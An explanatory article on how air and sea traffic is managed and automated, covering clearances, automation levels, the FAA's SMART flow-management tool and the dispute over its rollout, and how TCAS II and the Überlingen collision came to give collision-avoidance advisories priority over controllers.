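# Automated Traffic Management in Aviation and Shipping, and the Pressure Toward Full Automation

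## How is traffic in the air and at sea managed, and who decides?

Traffic management keeps aircraft or ships apart as they travel. In aviation it is called air traffic management, and it covers everything from planning routes weeks ahead to radioing an aircraft to turn away from another. Shipping has no service that covers as much. Ships follow common rules, the Collision Regulations (COLREGs), and a shore centre called a vessel traffic service (VTS) monitors them by radar and talks to them by radio near busy ports and straits. Two United Nations agencies set the international framework, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) for aircraft and the International Maritime Organization (IMO) for ships.

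An airliner in controlled airspace flies where a controller on the ground has cleared it to fly, while a ship's master, or captain, decides where the ship goes. Automation in aviation would therefore take over from controllers who each make decisions for many aircraft at once, whereas in shipping it would take over from the master of each ship.

### Three layers of protection

ICAO's *ATM Operational Concept Document*, which describes how air traffic management should work by about 2025, sorts the ways of preventing a collision into three layers: strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. It defines a conflict as any situation in which an aircraft may come closer to a hazard than the required minimum. The hazard can be other traffic, terrain, weather or the wake of a heavy aircraft.

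In strategic conflict management, airspace designers plan routes and flow managers match the number of flights to the capacity of airports and airspace, so that fewer conflicts arise later. Separation provision deals with the conflicts that planning did not remove. ICAO breaks it into four steps: detect the conflict from present positions and predicted paths, work out a solution, communicate it, and monitor the result. Software can do any one of these steps while a person does the rest. Collision avoidance starts only when separation has failed, and designers may not count collision avoidance equipment when they calculate whether separation provision meets its safety target.

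Separation minima are the smallest distances between aircraft that keep the risk of collision acceptable, for example 5 nautical miles horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Aircraft are adequately separated if they meet either minimum. Two airliners meeting head-on at 480 knots each close at 16 nautical miles a minute and would cover 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds, so controllers have to work from positions predicted minutes ahead. ICAO wanted the minima to reflect how well the person or automated system separating the aircraft can detect and solve a conflict, and it expected people to reduce complicated minima to a single value. The minima could therefore change if software took over the task.

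The same three layers roughly describe shipping. The passage plan and the traffic lanes on the chart are the planning layer. The officer on the bridge, sometimes with help from a VTS, keeps the ship clear of others, and a late turn or an emergency stop is the last resort. But the COLREGs require ships to pass at a "safe" distance rather than a fixed one like aviation's 5 miles, and the officer judges what is safe in the particular channel and weather. Somebody would have to define "safe" for those conditions before a computer could test a predicted path against it, as it can with 5 miles. The last two layers are also less distinct at sea. In the air, a different system with different information takes over when separation fails, whereas on a ship the same officer applies the same rules at six miles and at half a mile.

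### A flight from Pittsburgh to Chicago

The airline chooses a route and an altitude and files them as a flight plan. Flow managers may then delay the departure or change the route if too many flights are due to use the same runway or airspace. US controllers keep pre-planned alternative routes for when storms or congestion block the usual one. According to *ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation* (2015), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's manual for pilots, the code PITORDN1 stands for one complete alternative route from Pittsburgh to Chicago, so a controller can reroute a participating airline's flight using only that code.

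Before departure the crew receives a clearance, which is permission to proceed under stated conditions. It normally gives a limit (usually the destination airport), a departure procedure, a route and an altitude. Any of these may differ from what the airline asked for, and the pilots may refuse the clearance. They write it down and, once airborne, should read back altitudes, headings and runways so that the controller can catch a misheard number.

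A flight passes from one controller to the next, as an aerospace engineer who led a National Academies study of controller staffing explained to CNN. Ground controllers direct the aircraft to the runway and tower controllers clear it for take-off, mostly by looking out of the window. Approach control, which also handles departures, guides it up and away from the airport and hands it to one of 21 en route centres in the United States, where controllers work at large displays in dark, quiet rooms. Each display covers a sector, the block of airspace that one controller or small team handles. A sector where controllers line up arrivals for a busy airport may measure a few cubic miles, and a quiet en route sector more than 30,000. When a sector gets busy, a second or third controller joins in, or the centre splits it in two.

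The en route controller may amend the clearance at any time, and must move or hold the aircraft before it reaches the point where separation would be lost. The FAA says some puzzled pilots have asked what traffic they were avoiding and been told there was none, because the controller had dealt with a conflict far ahead. Controllers have no time to explain this on the radio, but pilots can write or telephone afterwards to ask why.

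Near Chicago, approach controllers fit the flight into the line for the runway. If the line is too long, they keep the aircraft circling in a holding pattern and tell the crew when to expect further clearance. A tower controller then clears the flight to land.

### How far a clearance binds the pilot

The US federal regulation *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, published online in the eCFR, prohibits a pilot in command from deviating from an air traffic control clearance, with three exceptions. The pilot may deviate after obtaining an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a resolution advisory from TCAS II, the on-board computer that tells crews to climb or descend when a collision is near. A pilot who deviates in an emergency or on a TCAS advisory must tell the controller as soon as possible. In good weather, outside the high-altitude airspace where airliners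 cruise, a pilot can also cancel the instrument flight plan.

The same regulations make the pilot in command the final authority over the operation of the aircraft. In practice, the two rules cover different decisions. The controller, who knows where the other aircraft are, decides where this one may go, and the pilot, who knows the state of this aircraft, decides whether it can safely go there. If a clearance would break a rule or endanger the aircraft, the FAA makes the pilot responsible for requesting another.

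A controller's clearance guarantees standard separation only between aircraft flying under instrument rules. In clear weather, other pilots may be flying by sight in the same area without the controller's knowledge, and the airline crew must watch for and avoid them.

ICAO uses the term "separator" for whoever is responsible for keeping an aircraft clear of a hazard. It must be clear who the separator is before separation begins, though the role may differ by hazard. For example, the pilot may be responsible for avoiding weather and terrain, and the control service for keeping the aircraft away from others. ICAO also made the aircraft's operator the default separator, with a control service taking the role only where safety or the design of the system requires it. Airliners in busy airspace do not fly that way. ICAO calls it full self-separation when an aircraft keeps itself clear of every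 hazard, which is close to how ships already sail.

### A container ship bound for Rotterdam

A ship's officers draw up a passage plan from berth to berth, and the master approves it. They don't need clearance from shore to follow it across the open sea.

Coming from the Atlantic, the ship reaches the Dover Strait and its traffic separation scheme, a pair of one-way lanes with a zone between them. Ships heading north-east keep to the lane on the French side, and vessels that must cross the lanes do so as close to a right angle as they can. The scheme prevents most head-on meetings, much as one-way routes do in the air. It gives no vessel priority, so if a ferry crosses ahead, the COLREGs still determine which of the two gives way. The officer of the watch, who runs the bridge on the master's behalf, decides when to turn and by how much.

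That officer's first duty is the look-out, which Rule 5 of the COLREGs requires of every vessel at all times, by sight, hearing and all other available means. The rule places the duty on the vessel without naming a person, but *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues in Vessel Manoeuvring* (He, 2024) argues from earlier versions of the rules that it falls on the master and crew. The paper adds that the officer has to watch every nearby vessel constantly, because a ship that poses no danger now may turn to avoid a third ship and end up on a collision course with the officer's own. In restricted waters or poor visibility, the master sends a crew member to the bow to help with the look-out and stand ready to drop the anchor.

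Closer to port, the ship enters the VTS area. According to IMO's *Vessel Traffic Services*, the ship reports in, usually by radio, and monitors a set frequency for warnings. The VTS centre may track the ship, and an operator may call it directly if there is a risk of an incident. Where the port regulates traffic flow, the operator also advises the ship when to proceed. A marine pilot, who is an expert on the local waters, comes aboard to help take the ship through the channel. The port assigns the berth, but the master remains responsible for the ship's course and speed.

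Liverpool opened the first harbour surveillance radar in 1948. As the equipment improved, some in shipping feared that people ashore would intrude on the master's responsibility. IMO responded in its 1985 guidelines by keeping decisions about navigating and manoeuvring the vessel with the master. Governments may set up a VTS where they think the traffic or the risk justifies it, but may make its use mandatory only within their territorial seas. In May 2026, IMO adopted the MASS Code, a non-mandatory safety code for remotely controlled and autonomous ships. Even this code keeps the master responsible at all times, on board or not, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026).

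Shipping differs from aviation here, but not completely. A VTS may only pass on weather warnings, or it may manage traffic extensively within a port and give instructions. An operator who tells ships when to enter a channel is doing something like an approach controller's sequencing, but does not take over the separator's role of keeping ships apart. A small group of mariners and officials was asked about a hard case in which a large ship in a narrow channel finds a small vessel in its way. The two pilots in the group said they would slow to the lowest speed at which the ship still steers, drop anchor if necessary, and call the VTS for assistance while tugs and pilot boats drove the small vessel off. They wanted help from shore but did not expect the VTS to solve the conflict for them.

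### A scale of automation

Software can inform the person who makes a traffic decision, recommend a decision, act unless that person vetoes the action, or act alone. The last two are full automation in the sense that nobody has to approve each decision.

Europe has an official automation scale for air traffic control that fits the one used here well. It appears in the *European ATM Master Plan* (2025), the modernisation plan of the SESAR Joint Undertaking, a partnership that steers European research on air traffic management. The four degrees of autonomy for ships presented in IMO's *Autonomous shipping* fit poorly.

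| Step | What the software does | What the person does | European control level | IMO ship degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | Gathers, analyses and displays information | Decides and acts | 0 | 1 |
| Recommend | Offers several options (level 1) or one best solution (level 2) | Chooses or approves | 1 and 2 | 1 |
| Act unless vetoed | Selects a solution and carries it out | Supervises and can override | 3 | No degree of its own |
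| Act alone | Decides and acts within set limits | Steps in when the software reaches those limits | 4 | 4 |

The most important difference is between European levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the software carries out a solution only after the controller has approved it or substituted another. At level 3, it goes ahead unless the controller objects, so doing nothing no longer stops it. The SESAR Joint Undertaking rates the human operator's authority as full up to level 2, partial at level 3 and limited at level 4. A sector can mix the two ways of working, because at level 3 the controller decides which aircraft the software will guide.

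At level 4, the highest on the scale, the software works alone and silently, but only within a predefined scope. It requests supervision when a situation falls outside that scope and returns to level 3 whenever a person intervenes. Under the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Automation roadmap*, Europe would still work at level 0 in 2030, then at level 2 in 2035, and at level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045.

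The four degrees of ship autonomy mix how much the software decides with where the people are. Degree 1 is a ship with its crew on board and some automated processes and decision support. This covers software that informs or recommends, but also an autopilot that holds a course while an officer watches. Degrees 2 and 3 are remotely controlled ships, with seafarers on board at degree 2 and without them at degree 3, and neither corresponds to a fixed level of automation. If a person ashore gives every helm order to a degree 3 ship, the software on board decides no more than it does on an ordinary ship. Degree 4 is a fully autonomous ship.

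IMO drew up the degrees of autonomy for a review of how existing treaties would apply to autonomous ships. It noted at the time that the order was not a hierarchy and that a ship might operate at several degrees in one voyage. The degrees have remained in use, and in May 2026 the marine insurer West had to explain in West P&I's *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)* that they have no mandatory status and were not designed to classify conventional ships in service. Shahbakhsh (2026), in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy*, grants that they gave the industry a common starting point but thinks they now hold the new code back, and would rather describe a ship by its operations. That approach is better for the question of who decides, because a ship may leave the look-out to software in open water and to an officer in the Dover Strait.

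## Which parts of air traffic management are already automated?

Software already makes most of the predictions in air traffic management, but people still make most of the decisions. Before a flight leaves, programs forecast how busy the airspace and runways will be. Once it is in the air, other programs work out its place in the arrival queue and check its path for conflicts with nearby aircraft. Nearly all of these tools only provide information or recommendations. The main exception is the assignment of departure slots, which computers have done for decades with little public notice.

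### Flow management and departure slots

Flow managers use software to forecast how many flights will enter each sector or reach each airport in a given period, based on airline schedules, flight plans and the positions of aircraft already flying. People set the capacity of each sector and airport, judging from the weather, the runways in use and the number of controllers on duty. If the forecast exceeds the capacity, a flow manager decides whether to restrict the traffic and how many flights an hour to let through.

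The software then shares out the delay. Suppose fog cuts an airport from 40 landings an hour to 30. The software lists the flights in the order they were due, gives each one the next free landing time, now two minutes after the last instead of one and a half, and subtracts the flying time to get a take-off time. The fortieth flight on the list lands 20 minutes late, and its passengers spend those 20 minutes at the gate instead of in a holding pattern. Eurocontrol, the agency that manages traffic flow across Europe, sends the airline a calculated take-off time, and the aircraft has to take off between 5 minutes before it and 10 minutes after. The United States runs a similar scheme, in which airlines can swap slots among their own flights.

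A flow manager approves the restriction and can adjust a single flight, but a restriction may cover hundreds of flights, and nobody approves each of these slots. Crews and towers have to keep to the times the program produces. This narrow decision, assigning slots, is already fully automated. Full automation is easier to accept here than elsewhere because the rule is simple, airlines know it in advance, and a badly chosen slot delays a flight by some minutes without bringing any two aircraft closer together.

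### Arrival sequencing

Arrival software begins handling a flight when it is perhaps 200 miles from its destination. It combines the planned route, the radar position, the forecast wind and the aircraft type to estimate when each flight will reach a point on the edge of the approach airspace. It then builds a landing order that spaces aircraft far enough apart to allow for the runway's capacity and the wake of heavy aircraft. If a flight would arrive before its turn, the controller's display shows how many minutes it needs to lose.

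The controller has to do the rest by slowing the aircraft, turning it off its direct path or holding it, and may also change the order. Slowing works only if it starts early, because an aircraft that drops from 450 to 420 knots loses only a little under two minutes over 200 miles.

The American version is Time-Based Flow Management (TBFM), and its use depends partly on local practice. At a 2026 Senate Commerce Committee hearing, a senator asked FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford whether managers should tell controllers to keep TBFM available at all times or only in certain conditions. The senator complained that airlines bunch their flights shortly before and after the hour. A sequencing tool can spread out such a peak, but only by delaying flights that the airlines have scheduled too close together.

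### Conflict detection and alerts

En route controllers also have software that looks for conflicts up to about 20 minutes ahead. It predicts each aircraft's path from the flight plan, the current clearance, the radar track, the aircraft's usual performance and the forecast wind, then compares the paths in pairs. When two paths come too close, the display marks the two aircraft and shows where and when the conflict would occur. In many systems the controller can enter a trial change, such as a different altitude, and see whether it removes the conflict before contacting the pilot.

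Controllers don't have to act on a predicted conflict, and often have good reason to wait. If the forecast wind is wrong by 10 knots, an aircraft will be more than 3 miles from its predicted position after 20 minutes, which is a large error when the minimum separation is 5 miles. Climbing aircraft are even harder to predict, because their rate of climb depends on their weight, which the ground software may not have. Designers therefore have to choose between more false warnings and more missed conflicts.

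Short-term conflict alert is a separate program for when planning has gone wrong. It projects each aircraft's current track and rate of climb or descent about two minutes ahead, largely without using the flight plan. Two airliners approaching head-on would be about 32 miles apart two minutes before they met. If the projection brings two aircraft closer than a set threshold, their labels flash on the controller's display, sometimes with a sound. The program sends nothing to the cockpit, so the controller must assess the alert at once and, if it is genuine, tell one of the aircraft to turn or level off.

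Straight-line projection causes false alarms when an aircraft is climbing to a level 1,000 feet below another. The system projects that the climb will continue through the other aircraft's altitude, although the crew has been cleared only to the lower level. Some systems avoid this by using the cleared altitude, but only if the controller has entered it into the system rather than just writing it on paper. In its outline of the wider modernisation programme, the FAA still lists as work to do the replacement of paper flight strips, on which airport tower controllers note each flight's details.

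### Clearances by text

Of ICAO's four steps in separating aircraft, software now does much of the detection, and data link handles communication. The controller picks a message from a fixed set, such as an instruction to climb or a new route, and the system sends it to one aircraft, where it appears as text in the cockpit. The crew presses a button to accept or refuse. On suitably equipped aircraft, the pilots can load a new route into the flight computer without retyping it.

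Data link software computes very little, and people have to act at both ends. A clearance takes effect only if the crew responds. Text prevents misheard numbers and frees a crowded radio frequency, which helps most with long route changes. But crews may take most of a minute to answer, so controllers still use voice for urgent turns. Data link matters to further automation mainly because any program that separated aircraft by itself would need a way to send them instructions, and data link already provides one.

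### How SMART produces a recommendation

The newest tool, the FAA's Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories (SMART), is for flow management. The FAA justifies it partly by growth, arguing in *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* that passenger flights, cargo and new kinds of aircraft compete for the same sky and that planning as before "will not keep up". When it announced the purchase in *MODERN SKIES* (2026), the agency also conceded that it reacts to bottlenecks when it should predict them, and that staff often gather weather and airport data from numerous screens and spreadsheets.

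In June 2026 the FAA gave the work to Air Space Intelligence, a Boston company whose Flyways AI program was already helping dispatchers at Alaska Airlines and other carriers plan routes. The contract is worth $875 million over 12 years, as Reuters reported in *US FAA taps ASI for software overhaul to improve flight schedules* (2026). It covers both SMART and Flow Management Data and Services, a larger system that will replace the FAA's ageing Traffic Flow Management System, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA's AI-Based Air Traffic Tools*, though news reports sometimes give the full sum as the price of SMART. SMART is an enhancement of the larger system but entered service first. Bedford told a House subcommittee on 1 December that the FAA had chosen it as a part it could test with airlines while the rest was in development, as MeriTalk reported in *FAA Chief Says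 SMART Tool Is Still in Validation*.

SMART takes in about 200 data streams, including airline schedules, flight paths, winds, turbulence, runway closures, airport capacity and controller staffing. The software predicts where demand will exceed capacity and looks for routes and departure times that would avoid the congestion, updating its forecasts as conditions change. The first demonstration was to cover only en route airspace at 24,000 feet and above, according to Daleo's *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*.

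Davis explains in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that SMART uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, the technology behind chatbots. Such a model learns from past data to estimate quantities such as flight demand in a sector at three in the afternoon. House Democrats worried that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information", a phrase that usually describes chatbots inventing facts. A forecasting model does not invent facts in that way, but the concern still applies because its forecasts can be badly wrong about a storm or a surge of traffic, particularly one unlike anything in its data.

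A recommendation from SMART, the FAA's air traffic tool, passes through several groups of people. According to Pope's *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool to all 22 US en route* (2026), FAA specialists at a SMART centre in Washington review the output before it goes to the agency's command centre in Warrenton, Virginia, which manages traffic flow for the whole country. The command centre passes the recommendation to the facilities responsible for the airspace, where managers decide whether to use it. If they accept a reroute, it goes to the airline, which can also decline it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026).

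SMART therefore recommends actions but doesn't take them, which leaves it further from full automation than the old slot programs. Phillip Buckendorf, the chief executive of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?* that the AI does the computation and a traffic manager decides. He is right about who has the authority, but his description may overstate how much a manager can check. A local manager may well know that a proposed route leads into a sector that is struggling that day, but nobody on shift can recalculate a forecast that draws on 200 data streams.

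### The first results

The FAA began limited use of SMART on 21 September 2026 with flights at the three main Washington-area airports, Reagan National, Dulles and Baltimore/Washington. On 10 November it announced that it was extending the tool to all its en route centres, of which it counts 22. It reported that SMART had helped reroute 180 flights in the Washington area, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel.

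That comes to 30 hours of flying and a little over 14,000 gallons in 50 days. It is also fewer than four flights a day, at airports that together handle well over a thousand take-offs and landings daily. So far the savings are small, though they may be real and worth having.

These figures are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. A rerouted flight never flew its original route, so the time saved depends on an estimate of how long that route would have taken. If the estimate came from SMART's own forecast, an error in the forecast could appear as a saving. Dispatchers and traffic managers were rerouting flights around storms long before SMART existed, and would have found a better path for some of the 180 anyway. The average also covers only the rerouted flights, leaving out any delay to other aircraft in the sectors that took the extra traffic. A few large savings can also raise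 an average. The FAA's chief technology officer, Rebecca Guy, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that one reroute had saved an hour, six times the average.

The FAA could settle most of this by having SMART produce recommendations every day, sharing them only on randomly chosen days, and comparing the delays of all flights on the two sets of days. Choosing individual flights at random would work less well, because moving one flight out of a crowded sector also helps the flights that stay in it.

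Delta Air Lines told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that FAA facilities around Atlanta had accepted 50 of 58 recommendations, and that 29 of its own flights had taken SMART reroutes around weather on 4 November. Local managers evidently found most of the suggestions workable, but the 86% acceptance rate is not enough to tell whether they examined each one or had got into the habit of agreeing.

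Bedford gave Congress an example instead of a statistic. A storm had moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed, and 19 flights bound for Reagan National had to divert. He said SMART's forecasts could have helped planners find routes around it. That is plausible, and the tool is meant for such cases, but the example only describes what SMART might have done. None of these figures measures safety either. FedScoop's *FAA unveils AI aviation data tool in Washington airspace* notes that the tool is meant to cut delays and cancellations.

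### The dispute over the rollout

Most of the criticism has been about speed and testing. On 9 October more than two dozen House Democrats asked Bedford and the Transportation Secretary, Sean Duffy, to pause SMART. In their letter, which the Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, they wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports, and that some front-line staff had heard of the launch only days ahead or not at all. They asked how the software performed in severe weather or with degraded data, whether a controller could override a recommendation after local managers had accepted it, and what would count as success in the 90-day evaluation planned before nationwide use. Four days later, 23 Democrats on the House transportation committee asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine both SMART and the larger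 flow system.

The FAA expanded SMART nationwide on day 50 of the 90-day period, which would have run to 20 December. It had already introduced the tool in the Atlanta, Miami and Jacksonville regions in October. Officials told NewsNation that they had tested it in phases, trained staff and carried out assessments before expanding, but the 10 November announcement did not answer the lawmakers' questions about testing or training. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again to ask what data had justified the move. According to CNA's *US lawmakers raise alarm at FAA decision to deploy aviation AI tool*, they cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns, and the agency declined to comment on those reports. AVweb's *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* reports that the lawmakers also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November,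 though the FAA has ruled out SMART as a contributor.

Controllers and dispatchers were cautious about SMART. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association said that it had not been involved in the tool's design, testing or implementation and could not comment on its effect on the workforce, according to WVIA's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Dave Riley, a retired controller, told NPR that SMART would be "another tool in the toolbox" and would do little about the controller shortage. A representative of the airline dispatchers' union, whose members would handle the suggested reroutes, said that its impact "remains to be seen". Airlines for America, the airlines' trade association, was enthusiastic, although the October letter quoted airline officials who doubted that the tool was ready to transform flight operations immediately.

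The FAA has consistently replied that its staff review every recommendation, local managers can reject it, controllers still keep aircraft apart, and the software runs separately from the systems in towers and en route centres. Duffy has even called the software essentially "dumb AI".

This is a good answer to the most alarming version of the complaint. Representative Don Beyer of Virginia, whose district includes Reagan National, had objected to a system that "holds Americans' lives in its hands". Speaking to Bedford eased some of his worries, according to FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace*, but he still signed the October letter. A wrong forecast from SMART would most likely make a flight late or needlessly long. At worst, it could help send too many aircraft into one sector, and the controllers there would have to cope. The safety risk is therefore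 lower than in separation, but not zero.

The reply is much weaker on the questions about testing. Human review gives some reason to expect that people will stop bad recommendations, but only an evaluation could show how often SMART makes them and how often reviewers notice. On 1 December, Representative Hank Johnson of Georgia asked which benchmarks had shown that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford named none, MeriTalk reported, but replied that the FAA had assigned a safety officer to the project and that the tool was separate from controllers' systems. He also said that the FAA had expanded SMART because aviation companies and others wanted to try it on routes outside the capital region, and that validation with the airlines was continuing. Nationwide use is therefore part of the test. That is defensible for a planning aid when everyone who handles its recommendations can ignore them,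 but the original plan was to finish the evaluation before expanding.

Airlines also have a stake in how binding the recommendations will be. At the Senate hearing, Bedford had said that the FAA needed to manage traffic itself "rather than rely on commercial airlines to simply schedule however they want". CAPA's *FAA Administrator* (2026) reports that on 20 October he said SMART was not meant to "nationalise" their schedules and would only give airlines recommendations to reduce conflicts. An airline can turn down a SMART reroute, but it still has to keep to its departure slot.

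## Why do pilots follow the collision-avoidance computer over the controller?

A controller can ignore a predicted conflict and a traffic manager can reject a reroute, but a crew is supposed to follow a TCAS II instruction to climb or descend even if the controller has just said the opposite. The main reason is that the computers on the two aircraft have already coordinated which one climbs and which descends. A controller who doesn't know this can send one aircraft back into the other's path. This happened over southern Germany in 2002, when the rules did not yet make clear which instruction to follow.

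### From radio query to climb order

According to the FAA's guide to TCAS II, the system works independently of both ground control and the aircraft's own navigation. It sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, the same devices that answer controllers' radar. It calculates distance from the delay before a reply and finds the bearing with a directional antenna. The reply usually contains the altitude. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder.

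Successive replies show how fast the distance is shrinking. TCAS divides the distance by this closing speed to estimate the time until the aircraft are closest, which engineers call tau. Between 20,000 and 42,000 feet, it issues a traffic advisory when tau falls to 48 seconds and a resolution advisory at 35 seconds. At a closing speed of 900 knots, the first advisory comes when the aircraft are 12 nautical miles apart and the second at 8.75.

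Tau alone would fail for aircraft that drift together slowly. At a closing speed of 36 knots, aircraft 35 seconds from meeting are only a third of a mile apart. TCAS therefore also applies a fixed distance of 1.1 nautical miles at these altitudes. It issues a resolution advisory only when the aircraft meet both this range test and a vertical test, which requires them to be about to reach the same altitude or already close to it.

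A traffic advisory is a spoken "traffic, traffic" and a highlighted symbol on a display. The pilots look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but may not manoeuvre on this alert alone. For a resolution advisory, the computer models a climb and a descent, assuming that the pilot responds within five seconds and reaches 1,500 feet a minute. It generally picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if the other direction gives enough separation, which is 600 feet at cruising altitudes. A pilot who takes the full five seconds to respond has 30 seconds left, in which the aircraft can climb or descend about 700 feet.

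TCAS II never instructs the pilot to turn. The software selects the manoeuvre, and the pilot switches off the autopilot and flies it by hand.

If both aircraft have TCAS II, the first computer to detect the threat selects a direction and sends the other a message that restricts it to the opposite one. Occasionally both select the same direction at the same moment. Every transponder has a unique address, and the computer on the aircraft with the higher address then reverses its selection. The crews don't have to talk to each other or to the controller.

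### The collision over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing routes near Lake Constance. The Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and the Boeing had two pilots aboard. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both aircraft. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, describes how little support that controller had.

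A second controller had gone to rest, as was usual on quiet nights. Technicians had disconnected the main telephone lines and switched the radar to a fallback mode, which removed the visual conflict alert without the controller knowing. A delayed Airbus was approaching Friedrichshafen, so the controller was working at two screens with different scales and radio frequencies while trying to call the airport on a backup telephone that did not work. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the conflict on their own alert system about two minutes before the collision. They tried to call Zurich eleven times but could not get through.

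The BFU reconstructed the last minute from the flight recorders:

| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | Traffic advisory | Traffic advisory |
| 43 | Begins telling the Tupolev to descend to 35,000 feet | | |
| 36 | | Pilot starts down as TCAS orders a climb | TCAS orders a descent, and the pilot complies |
| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | |
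| 22 | | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Does not hear the Boeing's report | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb | |
| 0 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was "guiding us down". A conflict alert sounded in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the room heard it. After seeing the Tupolev begin to descend, the controller thought the danger was over and turned back to the Airbus. All 71 people on the two aircraft died.

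The aircraft collided because the Boeing's crew followed TCAS while the Tupolev's crew followed the controller, and both were told to descend. Each order made some sense on its own. TCAS sent the Boeing down because it was already lower, by roughly 50 feet. The controller sent the Tupolev down, and its flight plan called for a descent to 35,000 feet soon afterwards. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them. The BFU also found that the controller's instruction, though too late to preserve the required separation, would still have prevented the collision if TCAS had not acted.

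TCAS could in principle have reversed its advisories and directed the Boeing to climb. But the version in use allowed a reversal only after the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction, and these two were descending almost together. Engineers had developed a modification before the accident, and in Eurocontrol's simulation it produced a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had complied. Version 7.1 of TCAS II, whose technical standard dates from 2008, includes new reversal logic for two aircraft climbing or descending together. *TCAS II version 7.1*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, reports that this version is now mandatory in European airspace.

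### The rule and the trial

The Tupolev's crew had reasons to follow the controller over TCAS. The aircraft's operations manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions and TCAS as an additional aid. ICAO's procedures left pilots free to use their "best judgement", although Eurocontrol and the FAA had already published clear instructions to follow the advisory. The BFU therefore listed contradictory regulations among the causes, along with the crew's descent and the late instruction from Zurich.

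In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to obey resolution advisories whatever the controller said before, during or after them. In 2004 it added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to an advisory. After the BFU published its report, Eurocontrol said that advisories took priority over everything except fundamentals such as avoiding the ground, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

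The FAA now tells pilots to follow the advisory when it conflicts with a controller's clearance, and notes that ICAO's documents contain similar guidance. The FAA's guidance goes further than the US regulation, which only permits pilots to deviate from the clearance. A crew may decline to follow the advisory only if doing so would endanger the flight or if the crew can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it. A crew that declines takes responsibility for the separation.

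Once a crew reports an advisory, the controller has a matching duty and must not issue an instruction that contradicts it. The controller is also no longer responsible for keeping that aircraft at standard separation. That responsibility resumes when the aircraft returns to its clearance or accepts a new one and separation is restored.

This arrangement still depends on a radio call. The Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report its descent, and the controller missed the message. The BFU recommended that aircraft send advisories to controllers automatically. TCAS can transmit them, but according to the FAA's guide, most controllers learn of an advisory only if the pilots report it.

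The criminal case concerned staffing and maintenance more than the contrary orders. In September 2007, a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide and acquitted four others. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (2007) reports that three managers received suspended 12-month prison sentences for tolerating only one controller on duty. The fourth employee, who had led the maintenance project, was fined 13,500 Swiss francs. DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007) adds a 90-day jail term for this defendant, but that may be a misunderstanding of the fine, since Swiss courts set such fines in daily units and 90 units of 150 francs come to 13,500.

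In 2004, before the trial, Vitaly Kaloyev stabbed the controller, Peter Nielsen, to death in Zurich. Kaloyev's wife and two children had died in the collision. A court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

### Why a computer could have the last word

At this stage the task is very narrow. TCAS chooses whether the aircraft should go up or down and sets a vertical speed, using little more than distances and altitudes. It doesn't have to consider the landing queue, the weather or the airline's schedule. The manoeuvre is also small and brief, and the aircraft then returns to its clearance.

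The controller has too little time to do the job as well as the computer. The radar picture in Zurich refreshed every 12 seconds, and the first instruction took almost eight seconds to say. A controller who learned of a conflict only at the 35-second threshold could lose 20 seconds before the first crew had heard the whole instruction, and would still have to speak to the second. Pilots are no better placed than the controller in the dark or in cloud. In the BFU's view, a pilot has "no better basis for his decision than TCAS can give".

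Encounters are also easy to simulate because they last less than a minute and involve few variables. Developers ran millions of simulated encounters while designing TCAS II. The FAA's safety studies found that TCAS would reduce near mid-air collisions by more than 90% for aircraft equipped with it, but would also cause some new ones. The argument for obeying TCAS is that it prevents far more near collisions than it causes, and a crew in the middle of an encounter cannot reliably tell whether obeying it will prevent one or cause one.

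Testing continued on real flights. In 1982 Piedmont Airlines flew a prototype for about 900 hours with the displays hidden from the pilots, while observers compared its advisories with the traffic. Five years later, pilots flew another 1,200 hours with displays they could see and act on.

However, the early studies wrongly concluded that 90% of advisories would move an aircraft vertically by less than 300 feet, too little to disturb other traffic. Simulation had tested the logic well but had not captured how people would respond to it. In service, pilots often climbed or descended much further, which disrupted controllers' work, and designers had to change the software, displays and training.

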